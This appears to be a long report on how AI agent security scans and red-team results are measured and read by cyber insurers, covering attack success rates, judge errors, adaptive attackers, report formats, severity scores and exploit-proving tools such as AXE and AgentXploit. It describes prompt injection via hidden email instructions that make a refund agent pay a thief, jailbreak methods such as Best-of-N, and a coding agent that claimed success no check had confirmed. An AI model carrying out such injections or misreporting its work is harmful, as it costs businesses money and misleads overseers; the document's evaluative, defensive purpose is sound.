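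Commercial scanners make similar choices. Palo Alto Networks counts a multi-turn attack as one attempt, however many messages it takes, and excludes attempts that end in an error from the success rate. If 100 attempts on the refund agent produce 6 successes and 40 errors, the reported rate is 10%, because only the 60 attempts that ran without an error are counted.

The choice of goals can matter even more. Suppose half the tests try to make an agent swear and the other half try to make it issue refunds it shouldn't. One shop's agent swears in 20% of the swearing tests but never issues a wrong refund. Another shop's agent never swears but issues wrong refunds in 20% of the refund tests. Both have an attack success rate of 10%, but an insurer would much rather cover the first.

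In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two success rates can be compared if both tests aim to measure the same quantity and do so accurately. They give several examples of published comparisons that fail this standard. One study used 160 supposedly harmful requests to test whether models would break their makers' usage policies. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of the ten requests about political activities, answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A model that answered all ten would score 100% in this category with only one clear violation.

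The choice of goals can also change which model looks safer. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, that model did at least as well as Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported, but it refused malicious requests from its own users less often than any other model compared. The refund agent faces both problems because its users are customers, some of whom try to steal.

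A high success rate doesn't show that a test is good at telling safe agents from unsafe ones. Kaur (2026) explains why in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time on unsafe agents and 10% of the time on safe ones, a failed attempt is nine times as likely to come from a safe agent as from an unsafe one, assuming equal numbers of each. If the attack still succeeds 90% of the time on unsafe agents but 85% of the time on safe ones, a failed attempt is only 1.5 times as likely to come from a safe agent, so it is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

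### Repeated tries

Attackers can usually send more than one email. If each try has a 2% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

Two reports on the same agent could give attack success rates of 2% and 87% and both be right, because one could measure the rate per try and the other the rate for a whole series of tries. The reader has to know which rate is reported.

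Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to produce content it should refuse, scored them on different numbers of responses. One method scored 89% using the best of 392 responses to each request, while the other scored 31% using a single response. Even a method with a 1% chance of success per response would have a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries.

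They also tested the effect of repetition alone. They sent each harmful request, unmodified, 50 times to the model Llama 2 7B, at a setting that made its responses more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best specialized attack in a large earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge.

Commercial scans also repeat their attacks. Palo Alto Networks runs each prompt in its library several times, because a model can respond differently to the same text, and counts the prompt once no matter how many runs succeed. If a scanner ran each prompt five times and counted it as successful if any run succeeded, a 2% chance of success per run would become a 9.6% chance per prompt.

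All these calculations assume that tries are independent, but real ones are not. Some goals are much harder to achieve than others, and attempts at the same goal often fail for the same reason. If the refund agent has no tool for looking up home addresses, every attempt to steal one will fail.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 shows the size of this effect. An automated attacker made 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios. With detectors for injected instructions switched on, 2.05% of the tries succeeded. If every try had had the same independent chance, about 39 of the 40 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 18 did. The success rate in those 18 averaged about 4.6%, while all 200 tries failed in each of the other 22.

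The formula, which assumes that attempts are independent, can be reasonably accurate for a few attempts but is inaccurate for many. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates for that model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. The formula predicts 38% after ten and 99% after 100.

Dependence can also help the attacker, who may learn from each refusal and write a better message. But repeated attempts also give the shop more chances to notice. A clerk who sees 100 strange complaints from one address can block it, but the results of a scan that records only the agent's responses would not reflect that defense.

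### How often judges are wrong

A judge can miss a successful attack or count a failed one as a success. The second error matters most when successful attacks are rare. Suppose 2% of attacks on the refund agent succeed, and the judge catches 90% of these but also counts 5% of the failed attacks as successes. The reported success rate will be about 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the reported successes will be false.

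Two agents' results may not be comparable even when the same judge scores them, because the judge's errors can differ between agents. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical example of two equally vulnerable systems, each with a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but reports average success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other. On the first system, it correctly flags 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones. On the second, those figures are 90% and 30%. In practice, researchers who tested Claude 2.1 found that their judges often mistook one of its characteristic safe responses for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models.

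Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, measured how much the reported success rate depends on the judge. They applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 replies, half from each of two Llama models. The rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human reviewer's labels gave 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. All eight judges agreed on 928 replies, nearly all of them failed attacks. Most of the attacks that the human reviewer counted as successful were among the other 112.

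Two of the judges disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. One failed to flag many of the newer model's replies to requests for fake news and fake reviews. The other flagged many of the same model's refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons. Some disagreements were about definitions, and no judge was clearly wrong. When a model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, some judges counted it as harmful and others treated it as a joke. The human labels are a useful reference, but they came from one reviewer and may not always be right.

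The cutoff for success also affects the measured rate. When one judge rated replies from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Few studies explain such choices well. Of 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 did not define harm.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reached a harsher conclusion using 6,642 human labels. Its four judges did only slightly better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. This exaggerates how bad judges are in ordinary use, because the sample contained only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the easily judged plain refusals. However, a scan report lists flagged replies as successful attacks, so the result is a good reason to check them by hand.

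The more attempts an attack makes, the more likely a judge is to report a false success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, it will report at least one false success in 63% of runs of 100 failed attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem in an attack called Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts. Best-of-N appeared to be the best attack in one comparison, but was the worst after the researchers corrected for false successes. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes made the same mistake.

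Judges can also be too lenient. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two experts checked 270 of a judge's verdicts. The judge had missed 26 harmful replies and wrongly flagged about 10 harmless ones, so the attack success rate based on its verdicts was too low.

Most of this evidence concerns text, and judging an agent's actions may be easier. *TAMAS* (2025) compared a language model's verdicts on 140 agent logs with human labels. On a combined measure of precision and recall, the model scored 100% for prompt injection but 75% for attacks in which agents deliberately contradict one another. These scores are rough because the 140 logs were divided among six kinds of attack.

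For some goals, a simple rule can replace the language model. For example, a program can check whether the refund agent sent money to a card that the customer didn't use for the order. Such a rule will miss harm that its author didn't foresee, such as a refund to the right card for goods the shop never got back. In the agent tests in *INFUSE* (2026), a language model classified 19.6% of attacks as successful, while rule-based checks counted 15.4%. The rules could have missed real successes, the model could have misclassified failed attacks as successful, or both.

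Both vendors let customers correct mistaken verdicts. Palo Alto Networks keeps the original verdict and uses corrections from its attack library scans to guide the judge in later scans of the same agent. This should help if the shop corrects errors in both directions, but disputing only the attacks marked successful could make the judge too lenient.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A fixed test set sends the same prewritten attacks to every agent. This costs little to run and makes results easier to compare, but it tends to understate what a determined attacker can do. Developers can train their models to resist published attacks, and the attacks don't change when an agent refuses.

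In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Their automated attackers repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results and revised the most promising ones. Against most of the defenses, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. One defense repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on its task. Fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive attacker succeeded more than 95% of the time.

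An attacker that learns from a judge's scores may learn to fool the judge instead of the agent, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. Judge errors are therefore unlikely to explain the high success rates. But the attackers had large computing budgets, and some could see how confident a detector was that their message was an attack, whereas a thief emailing a shop would see only the reply. The results show that these defenses can be broken, but not how often real attackers would break them.

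Newer models still show a gap between fixed and adaptive tests. The table gives results from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 for three Claude models, all without the extra detectors for injected instructions. Gray Swan supplied both tests. The fixed test used 1,804 attacks from its competitions, and the adaptive test used its automated attacker, Shade.

| Model | Fixed attacks: success within 1 try | Fixed attacks: success within 15 tries | Adaptive coding attacks: successful tries | Adaptive coding attacks: scenarios with a success in 200 tries |
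|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did best on the fixed attacks but much worse than Opus 5 against Shade, the adaptive attacker. A buyer who saw only the fixed results would have picked the model that Shade broke more than three times as often. The difference in tasks between the two tests doesn't explain the gap for Fable 5.1. The fixed test also included tool use and operating a computer through its screen, but on the coding tasks alone, its attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time within 15 tries.

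The adaptive test favored the attacker. Gray Swan had trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios with earlier Claude models before running it on the new models. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection when they try repeatedly. Anthropic has an interest in saying this, but it is correct. The shop's attackers will probably do worse per email than Shade, unless they can buy the same kind of agent and practice on it.

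Automated attackers can also be weaker than people. In a subset of Nasr and colleagues' tests, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human participants succeeded in all of them. The humans had an advantage because more than 500 of them took part. Still, a scanner's failure to break the refund agent doesn't mean that a large group of motivated people would also fail.

Results for a model also depend heavily on the agent built around it. VentureBeat reported that injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards, the chance of a successful attack reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Most public tests use simulated environments, but the AI company Reflection says in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it is sponsoring a three-week Gray Swan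 contest with prizes for prompt injections that work against production agent software. Even those results won't cover the refund agent's instructions, tools and spending limits, which the shop has to test for itself.

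## What a scan report tells an insurer

Suppose the shop scans its refund agent and sends the report to an underwriter. The scanner ran 200 test attacks and counted 12 as successful. The report contains two high-severity findings, five medium-severity findings, an overall score for the agent, the test conversations and suggested fixes.

### Reading the report field by field

The underwriter first has to establish which agent the scanner tested. If the report records that agent's model, instructions, tools and limits, the underwriter can compare them with those in the insurance application. A name or web address isn't enough, because the applicant could have scanned a copy that differs from the live agent. The underwriter also needs the scan date, to check whether the applicant has changed the agent since.

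The tester's access affects how to read the results. A black-box tester sees only what goes into the agent and what comes out, while a white-box tester can also see internal details such as the agent's instructions. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) points out that judging whether an agent stays within its limits depends on how much of it the evaluator can observe. If a tester with no inside knowledge gets a wrongful refund, a thief probably could too. A tester's failure to get one is more reassuring if the tester tried hard and had read the agent's instructions.

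A scan in which every attack fails is stronger evidence of security when it includes more attempts. If 20 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at a 95% confidence level. With 2,000 failed attacks, that upper limit drops to about 0.15%. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent and resemble the attacks the agent will face, so the real uncertainty is greater.

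An agent may not respond to every attack in a scan. Prisma AIRS can still report on the scan if the share of attacks that got a response is above a threshold set by the customer. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Reports*, such a report has a label and gives that share as a percentage. The missing responses may not be random. If the refund agent tends to time out in long conversations, the scan will be missing responses to many of its multi-turn attacks.

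Counts of findings by severity are easy to misread, because they include false positives and scanners define "high" differently. elfrost (2026), in *Giskard-AI/giskard-oss*, describes a code scan of Giskard's open-source testing library that produced 27 findings, 26 of them rated high. On review, none needed fixing. This is one small project's review of one scan, but an underwriter shouldn't reject the shop over two high-severity findings without reading them.

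The transcripts are the most useful part of the report. They might show that ten of the twelve successful attacks got the agent to write something rude and two got it to issue a refund. They also let the underwriter check the scanner's verdicts, which are often wrong.

An insurer can make the report's suggested fixes, such as an upper limit on refunds, a condition of cover. A recommendation is not evidence that the shop has followed it, though. Giskard lets customers save a successful attack as a test case, so the shop could repeat the attack after the fix and show that it now fails, although a reworded attack might still work.

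### Three formats compared

*Export Summary Report*, from the security company Akto, describes a short report for executives and compliance teams. A shop might attach this kind of report to an insurance application. The table compares Akto's report with those from Prisma AIRS and Giskard. Giskard's *Vulnerability Scanning* explains the grades in its report.

| | Prisma AIRS agent scan | Giskard scan | Akto summary export |
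|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | Risk score and attack success rate | Grade from A to D, or N/A if there is too little data | Number of issues and of affected components |
| What determines it | Goals achieved, and how many techniques and how much sophistication that took | Share and severity of successful attacks | Count of issues |
| Number of attacks | Included | In the detailed results | Not listed |
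| Conversations | Included | In the detailed results | Not listed |

Akto's summary gives the scan's start and end times, the number of hosts scanned, and the issues by severity and category. It leaves out the number of attacks, so the reader can't tell whether five issues came from 50 attacks or 5,000. It also leaves out the conversations, so nobody outside the company can check whether the issues are real.

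The Prisma AIRS risk score contains more information, but it is calculated differently for each type of scan. For a scan with prewritten attacks, the score runs from 0 to 100 and depends on the number and severity of successful attacks. For a scan by an attacking agent, it depends on how many goals the attacker achieved and how hard they were to achieve. Palo Alto Networks lists these factors but doesn't give their weights, so a score of 30 from one type of scan may not mean the same as a 30 from the other.

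A Giskard grade does not show which tests the customer chose. Customers can run whole categories of attack or pick individual ones, and an A means only that none of the chosen attacks worked. The shop could get an A by testing for offensive language alone. Giskard warns that a scan with no findings does not mean the agent is safe.

The same weakness can look very different depending on the report format. Suppose one attack in 200 gets the refund agent to pay a thief, and each scanner rates this as critical. Prisma AIRS would report an attack success rate of 0.5%, which sounds excellent. Akto would list one critical issue. Giskard might give the agent a D, its worst grade, because it defines a D by the presence of critical findings, though it also considers the share of attacks that succeed.

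Letter grades from different services aren't comparable either. Giskard's lowest grade is D, but the scanning company middleBrick grades from A to F. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, also uses A to F in its RiskRubric, but it grades models instead of agents and counts qualities such as transparency and reputation alongside security. The refund agent could run on a model graded A and still have no limit on refunds.

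Even one company's results can change meaning over time. Giskard's *Release Notes* (2026) record that in September the company began labeling crashed checks in its evaluations as errors instead of failures. An agent's failure count could therefore fall even if the agent hadn't changed. In November Giskard added an automated audit that gives an "AI Trust level". Customers can choose a light audit for a quick first look or a full one that tests every risk scenario, so the level means little unless the reader knows which audit the customer ran.

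### When the customer changes a verdict

In a Prisma AIRS agent scan, the customer can change the judge's verdict on an attack and then press "Re-Evaluate Score", which recalculates the risk score, the attack success rate and the results for each category. If the shop decides that nine of the 12 successful attacks were failures, the attack success rate falls from 6% to 1.5%.

The shop may be right. A judge might have flagged an email in which the agent only explained the returns policy. But the shop might also have relabelled a promise to refund an ineligible order as good customer service. According to Palo Alto Networks, the CSV and PDF files that customers can download from an agent scan both keep the original verdict, the corrected one, who changed it and when. An underwriter can read the nine conversations and decide whether the changes were fair. Nine changes in the shop's favor on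 the day before it applied for insurance would deserve extra scrutiny. If the shop only copies "1.5%" into an application form, the underwriter won't see that any verdicts were changed.

Giskard's customers can mark a finding as a false positive, which immediately updates the grade. The label also covers behavior that the customer expects or considers irrelevant to its use of the agent. The customer's insurer may disagree about what is irrelevant, especially if the insurer pays for the resulting loss. Giskard's guide to reviewing results does not mention any record of the earlier grade, so an underwriter should ask for that grade.

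An insurer should therefore ask for the full export as well as the summary. In Prisma AIRS, the CSV file contains every attempt, while the PDF for a scan with prewritten attacks details only the successful ones. The attempts marked as failed matter because the judge may have missed some successes, and the shop has little reason to look for them.

Beagle Security's *Why cyber insurers are asking for penetration test reports* argues that insurers want a structured report instead of raw scanner output. Beagle Security sells such reports, but an underwriter with dozens of applications to read probably does want a summary first. The shop also has good reason to hesitate before sharing the full export, which contains working attacks on its agent. It could fix the weaknesses first, or let the underwriter inspect the file without keeping a copy. Anyone can edit a CSV file, so an insurer that doubts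 the file should get a copy directly from the scanning company.

### What severity scores measure

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the technical severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. The assessor considers how an attacker would reach the flaw, whether they would need an account or another person's help, and how much damage the attack could do to the system and its data. The current version, 4.0, came out in November 2023, as Red Hat reported. NIST, the US standards agency, lists scores from 7.0 to 8.9 as high and scores of 9.0 or higher as critical.

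A "high" or "critical" severity label doesn't narrow the list of flaws much. Epoch AI's *Data on cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counted 12,087 flaws published in November as of the 21st, and about half were rated high or critical.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security research site. It covers only flaws with a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of software flaws. The current version went live on 15 June 2026 and scores more than 318,000 flaws, according to *EPSS V5 Is Here* by Empirical Security, the company that trains the model. A new version alone can change a score, so a report should give the version and date of each score. For example, cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5613* records one flaw's estimate rising from 0.09% to 0.69% on the day the current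 version was released.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, is developing a score for agents called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current version in March as a joint publication with AIUC-1, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's certification standard. AIVSS starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to ten features of the agent, such as whether it acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are and whether it keeps long-term memories. Each feature scores 0, 0.5 or 1. The formula is

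AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (sum of features ÷ 10) × threat multiplier] × mitigation factor.

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the weakness, 0.97 if someone has shown a working attack, and 0.5 if the weakness is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 with weak or no safeguards, 0.83 with partial ones, and 0.67 with strong ones.

Take the finding that a hidden instruction in an email can make the refund agent pay a thief. Suppose an assessor gives it a CVSS score of 6.9, which is medium, because anyone can send the email but each refund does limited damage. The agent acts without approval and takes instructions in ordinary language, so it scores 1 for each of those features. With 0.5 for each of four others, the sum is 4. The scanner has shown a working attack and the shop has no safeguards, so the AIVSS score is

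[6.9 + 3.1 × 0.4 × 0.97] × 1 ≈ 8.1,

which is high. The finding has no EPSS score, because a weakness in one shop's agent has no CVE number. If the agent's MCP server had a published flaw, EPSS could estimate the chance that attackers would exploit that flaw somewhere, but not the chance that they would choose this shop.

CVSS measures how severe a technical flaw is, EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to use a known flaw, and AIVSS measures how much the agent's capabilities worsen the flaw. None of them measures the loss in dollars, so an agent that can refund $50 and one that can refund $50,000 could get the same three scores.

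AIVSS also has some odd properties as a guide for insurers. If the shop has a clerk approve every refund, the feature for acting without approval drops to 0, but the score falls only from 8.1 to 7.8 because the formula gives all ten features equal weight. The clerk might prevent most of the losses. If the assessor also accepts the clerk's checks as a strong safeguard, the score is multiplied by 0.67 and drops to 5.2. With that multiplier, no weakness can score above 6.7, which is medium. The assessor's opinion of the safeguards can matter more than anything else in the calculation, so the underwriter needs to see the evidence for it. OWASP tells assessors to assume weak safeguards unless they can demonstrate otherwise, and it calls the 0.67 multiplier provisional.

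OWASP also warns against averaging scores across findings, because the difference between 5 and 6 may not represent the same amount of harm as that between 9 and 10. An underwriter should look at the worst findings individually. Even then, AIVSS may not separate them well. OWASP's ten worked examples start with CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, but AIVSS rates all of them high or critical.

### A scan sold as insurance evidence

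Some companies sell scans specifically for insurance applications. Tenable, a security company, offers a report that customers can choose to submit to cyber insurers. middleBrick scans APIs, the interfaces that programs use to exchange data. Its page *Cyber insurance renewal evidence* presents a scan of less than a minute as part of the evidence a company can show when it renews its policy, but names no insurer that accepts the results.

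middleBrick discloses on the same page that its scanner does not certify compliance or test for SQL injection, and that customers should validate the findings themselves. Its *Escape review* adds that the scanner does not detect business-logic flaws or replace a human penetration tester for high-stakes audits. A refund that breaks the shop's policy is a typical business-logic failure, because the shop loses money even though the software works as designed.

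middleBrick does test AI systems. middleBrick's *LLM / AI Security* lists up to 18 test attacks, including hidden instructions in documents and attempts to misuse tools. Eighteen failed attacks are weak evidence of safety, though, for the same reason as the 20 above. The scanner also needs a web address to attack, and the refund agent reads email. The shop could scan its website, get an A and send it to an insurer without having tested the agent at all.

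middleBrick's home page says it sends "only GET and HEAD requests", which normally read data without changing anything, but its AI tests send text in POST requests, and one tries to trigger a destructive tool call. middleBrick suggests that worried customers scan a test copy first. The home page also advertises an F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, of over 80%. A scanner could score 80% by finding every weakness while a third of its findings are false, or by reporting only real weaknesses but missing a third of them. An underwriter would worry much more about missed weaknesses than about false findings.

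middleBrick's free plan includes three scans a month, and its customers can delete results at any time. Giskard also allows deletion. There are good privacy reasons to allow it, but it also makes it easier for a business to submit only its best result. An underwriter can't tell whether a business has done this from a report on one scan, even a complete one, so they have to ask the scanning company for the scan history.

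### What an outsider needs to check a report

| The report must contain | So that an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| The agent's model, instructions, tools and spending limits | Whether this is the agent the insurer would cover |
| The date, the scanner's version and the tester's access | Whether the agent or scanner has changed, and how demanding the test was |
| The attacks chosen and those left out | Whether the test covered expensive failures, such as wrongful refunds |
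| The number of attempts, repeats and errors | Whether the success rate is right and how uncertain it is |
| Every conversation and tool call, including failed attacks | Whether the judge's verdicts are right |
| Original verdicts and all later changes | Whether the customer improved its own score |
| The method and version behind each score | Whether the score follows from the findings |

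## From a reported weakness to a proven exploit

A finding in a scan report is a prediction that an attacker could misuse some part of the agent. Proof of exploitation is a demonstration of that misuse, with enough detail for someone else to repeat it. Many findings are never proven, because they are wrong or nobody has time to check them.

### One finding in five steps

Suppose a code scan reports that the refund agent's refund tool accepts any card number. The model fills in the number, and the tool passes it to the payment company without checking that the customer paid with that card. So far this is only a suspicious pattern, meaning that the code resembles code that caused trouble elsewhere.

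The next step is to look for a path an attacker can reach. A developer traces the card number backwards and finds that it comes from the model, which reads customers' emails unfiltered. A stranger can therefore influence the number by writing an email. The same code would be much less worrying if only a clerk's internal program could call the tool.

Finding a path in the code doesn't prove that the model will follow it, so a tester tries to reproduce the attack in a test copy with invented customers and a dummy payment system. The tester sends 50 emails with a hidden instruction to refund an order to a new card, and three work. Once someone knows how to exploit an ordinary software flaw, the exploit usually works every time, but this one works about 6% of the time. If the tries are independent, a second tester who sends the same email ten times has a 54% chance of seeing every attempt fail.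 The proof therefore has to include the number of tries as well as the text of the email.

The live system may behave differently, so with the shop's permission, the tester buys a kettle and emails the agent until it requests a refund to a second card that the tester also owns. Many payment companies send refunds only to the card that paid. If this one does, the agent's weakness is real but harmless until the shop switches to a payment company that accepts such requests.

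The last step is to demonstrate harm. An accepted refund might wait in a queue until a clerk cancels it, so the tester has to check whether the money reaches the second card. If it does, the tester has shown that the shop can lose the price of a kettle, say $40. An underwriter would also want to know how many refunds go through before a limit or a person stops them. Five successful refunds in a day would show a loss of $200, and any larger figure would be an estimate.

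### The Jev test and base rates

The first step produces far more candidates than anyone can take through the other four. *An AI Model Caught 9 Of 10 Flaws* (Hinton, 2026), an article for the trade site Cyber Insurance News, describes a test that the security company Escape published in October 2026. Escape gave 20 code snippets of about 20 lines each to Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that classifies code instead of writing text. Ten snippets had a real flaw and ten were safe. In a run that cost less than a tenth of a cent, Jev caught nine of the ten flaws but also flagged five of the ten safe snippets.

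Escape sells penetration tests that prove each finding with a working attack, so it benefits when unproven findings look unreliable. But it calls the test "a small experiment, not a benchmark", and it made the task easier by giving Jev only the relevant code instead of a whole application.

Half the snippets in the test had flaws, a much higher share than in most real code. This matters because false alarms come from safe code, and a real application has a lot of it. The table applies Jev's error rates to 1,000 snippets, of which 5% are flawed.

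| | Escape's test | 1,000 snippets, 5% flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed snippets | 10 | 50 |
| Flawed snippets that Jev flags | 9 | 45 |
| Safe snippets | 10 | 950 |
| Safe snippets that Jev flags | 5 | 475 |
| Precision | 9/14 = 64% | 45/520 ≈ 9% |

Jev performs equally well in both columns, but more than nine in ten of its alarms in the second are false. To reach even 50% precision there, it would have to flag no more than 45 of the 950 safe snippets, or just under 5%.

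The 9% figure is very uncertain. With five false alarms in ten safe snippets, the 95% confidence interval for the true false-alarm rate runs from about 19% to 81%, which would put precision in the larger sample between about 5% and 20%. Other scanners may do much better. Rogers tried several AI code scanners and reported on his blog that they had low false-alarm rates.

Dolan-Gavitt (2025) argues in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* that software flaws are so rare that most alarms are false even when the AI model searching for them is very accurate. Dolan-Gavitt works for XBOW, which sells AI penetration tests.

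Background information can remove some false alarms. In a second experiment, Escape gave Jev the application's business wiki and ran it on alarms already known to be false. This reduced the number left for a person to review by 20.7%. Escape has not yet confirmed that this filter would keep the real flaws.

### What it costs to check findings by hand

Scanning is now cheap enough that checking the results can cost hundreds of times as much. Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* describes a scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code. An AI model took seven hours, charged $315 and returned 3,560 findings. Contrast assumed that an engineer who costs $72 an hour would need half an hour to judge each one:

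3,560 × 0.5 hours × $72 ≈ $128,000.

Contrast sells software that monitors applications while they run, so it has a reason to make code scans look expensive. Nobody spent the $128,000, and a sensible team wouldn't read every finding. Checking only the 1,000 findings that the scan rated high severity would cost $36,000 on the same assumptions, which is still more than 100 times the cost of the scan.

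One of the false alarms shows why each finding takes so long to check. The scanner reported a critical SQL injection because the code inserted a value into a database query without making it safe. But the value was a hardcoded constant, so no attacker could change it. An engineer had to trace the value to its origin to find that out.

Contrast also tried using AI models to check the findings. When Claude reviewed 523 findings that Claude had produced, it confirmed 1.1% and marked 73% as needing more analysis. A panel of three models from different companies confirmed 14.9%, but when engineers reviewed the panel's results, half of the remaining findings were false. The internet company Cloudflare recommends using one model to find flaws and a different one to validate them. That probably helps, but two models that read the same code can make the same mistake about how it runs.

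### AXE: trying to exploit a reported flaw

Instead of reading a finding more carefully, a tester can attack the system and see what happens. *AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes software from Drexel University that does this for web applications. The software receives the type of the suspected flaw, its location in the code, the application's source code and a running copy to attack, but no description of the flaw or instructions for exploiting it.

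AXE divides the work among several AI agents. A "Strategist" forms a theory about how an attacker could reach the suspicious code. It can have an "Explorer" look up facts in the source code, such as whether a page requires a login. An "Exploiter" then sends the attack requests and records the responses. After each attempt, a separate program checks whether the attack had a definite effect, such as reading a protected file or changing a database. If the attack failed, the Strategist revises its theory and tries again. If it succeeded, another component writes instructions for reproducing it.

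Sajadi and colleagues tested AXE on 40 critical flaws from CVE-Bench, a collection of real flaws in web applications. AXE exploited 12 of them, or 30%, in at least one of five runs. Tools that could attack the running application but couldn't see the code or the report exploited 10%. A single AI agent with the same information as AXE exploited 17.5%, so in relative terms the report and source code contributed at least as much as splitting the work among several agents. For 11 of the 12 successes, the researchers could follow AXE's written instructions in a fresh copy of the application and get the same result. In the twelfth, the attack worked but AXE wrote it up incorrectly.

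These success rates are out of date because AXE ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but the failures are still informative. The researchers analyzed 25 of them, some of which had several causes. In 15, AXE misunderstood what the flaw allowed. In 11 it attacked the wrong part of the application, and in 11 it missed a requirement such as logging in first. In three it assumed a defense that didn't exist, and in two it declared the flaw unexploitable without exploring enough.

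Sajadi and colleagues also tried AXE on Letta, an open-source platform for AI agents. The code scanner Semgrep had reported 122 findings in Letta. The researchers picked the nine that involved running text as code or loading code dynamically, and AXE exploited four of them. In one of those four cases, Letta rejected AXE's first requests because they were badly formed. AXE used the error messages to correct the format, then ran its own code on the server and read a sensitive file.

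Three of the four successful attacks used the same known flaw, which Semgrep had flagged in several places. The fourth used a different flaw that had no public record, though Letta's developers had already removed it from the latest version. An underwriter who counted proven findings would therefore count the first flaw three times. The researchers examined the other five findings by hand and found no way for an outsider to exploit them. Nobody tried the remaining 113, so the experiment doesn't show what share of Semgrep's findings were real. AXE took about eight minutes per finding, while Contrast estimated that an engineer would need half an hour.

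### AgentXploit: finding and exploiting flaws in agents

AXE starts with someone else's report of a flaw. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built specifically for AI agents that must also find the flaw. Its Analyzer reads the agent's code and looks for routes from anything an attacker controls to an operation that could do damage. For each route, it records the entry point, the dangerous operation, the relevant lines of code and the conditions the attack needs. The Exploiter then turns the route into an attack on an isolated running copy of the agent and revises the attack when it fails.

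The developers of the refund agent could use AgentXploit before launch, since they have the code. A thief couldn't use it in the same way but could carry out the attacks it finds, because the Exploiter may act only through a channel an attacker would have, such as an email or an uploaded file. Changing the target's files directly doesn't count as a successful attack.

Liang and colleagues tested the system on 72 published flaws they collected from 12 open-source agent projects, including ten flaws from OpenClaw. Each flaw comes with a working copy of the vulnerable version and a deterministic verifier, a program that uses fixed rules to check whether the attack had the specified effect. AgentXploit found and exploited 59.3% of the flaws on average over three runs. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using the same model, reached 38.4%, or 46.3% when it could use as much computing as AgentXploit.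 Results varied a lot between projects. In the first run, AgentXploit succeeded on 86% of the 22 flaws from one project but only 48% of the other 50.

Finding the route was harder than exploiting it. When told what the flaw was, the Exploiter succeeded 88.0% of the time, but the Analyzer found only 71.8% of the routes by itself. One flaw was in a function that AutoGPT, an early AI agent, used to download code. The function added the user's GitHub password key to whatever web address the model supplied and accepted addresses on any server, so an attacker could obtain the key by getting the model to request an address on the attacker's server. Codex opened the right file but moved on to an unrelated one without recognizing the flaw.

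Some of AgentXploit's unproven candidates were also false alarms. Liang and colleagues checked all five that it reported for one project. Two were flaws that the test covered, one was another real security problem, and two were false alarms. Five is too few to estimate its precision, but the two errors show why the system treats a route as a guess until an attack succeeds.

A successful attack may also go unnoticed. Liang and colleagues sent three ordinary requests to the target before and after each of seven successful attacks, and every request worked. Three of the seven attacks got past a standard set of web firewall rules. The refund agent could likewise keep answering honest customers normally while it paid a thief.

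### Who decides that an attack worked

An AI agent that runs attacks can still raise false alarms, because it can be wrong about whether an attack succeeded. In 92 of 216 runs on Liang and colleagues' benchmark, Codex declared that it had finished although the verifier had confirmed no successful attack. Dolan-Gavitt shows an agent that tried to steal a server's password file but, because of a misplaced quotation mark, read the one on its own computer.

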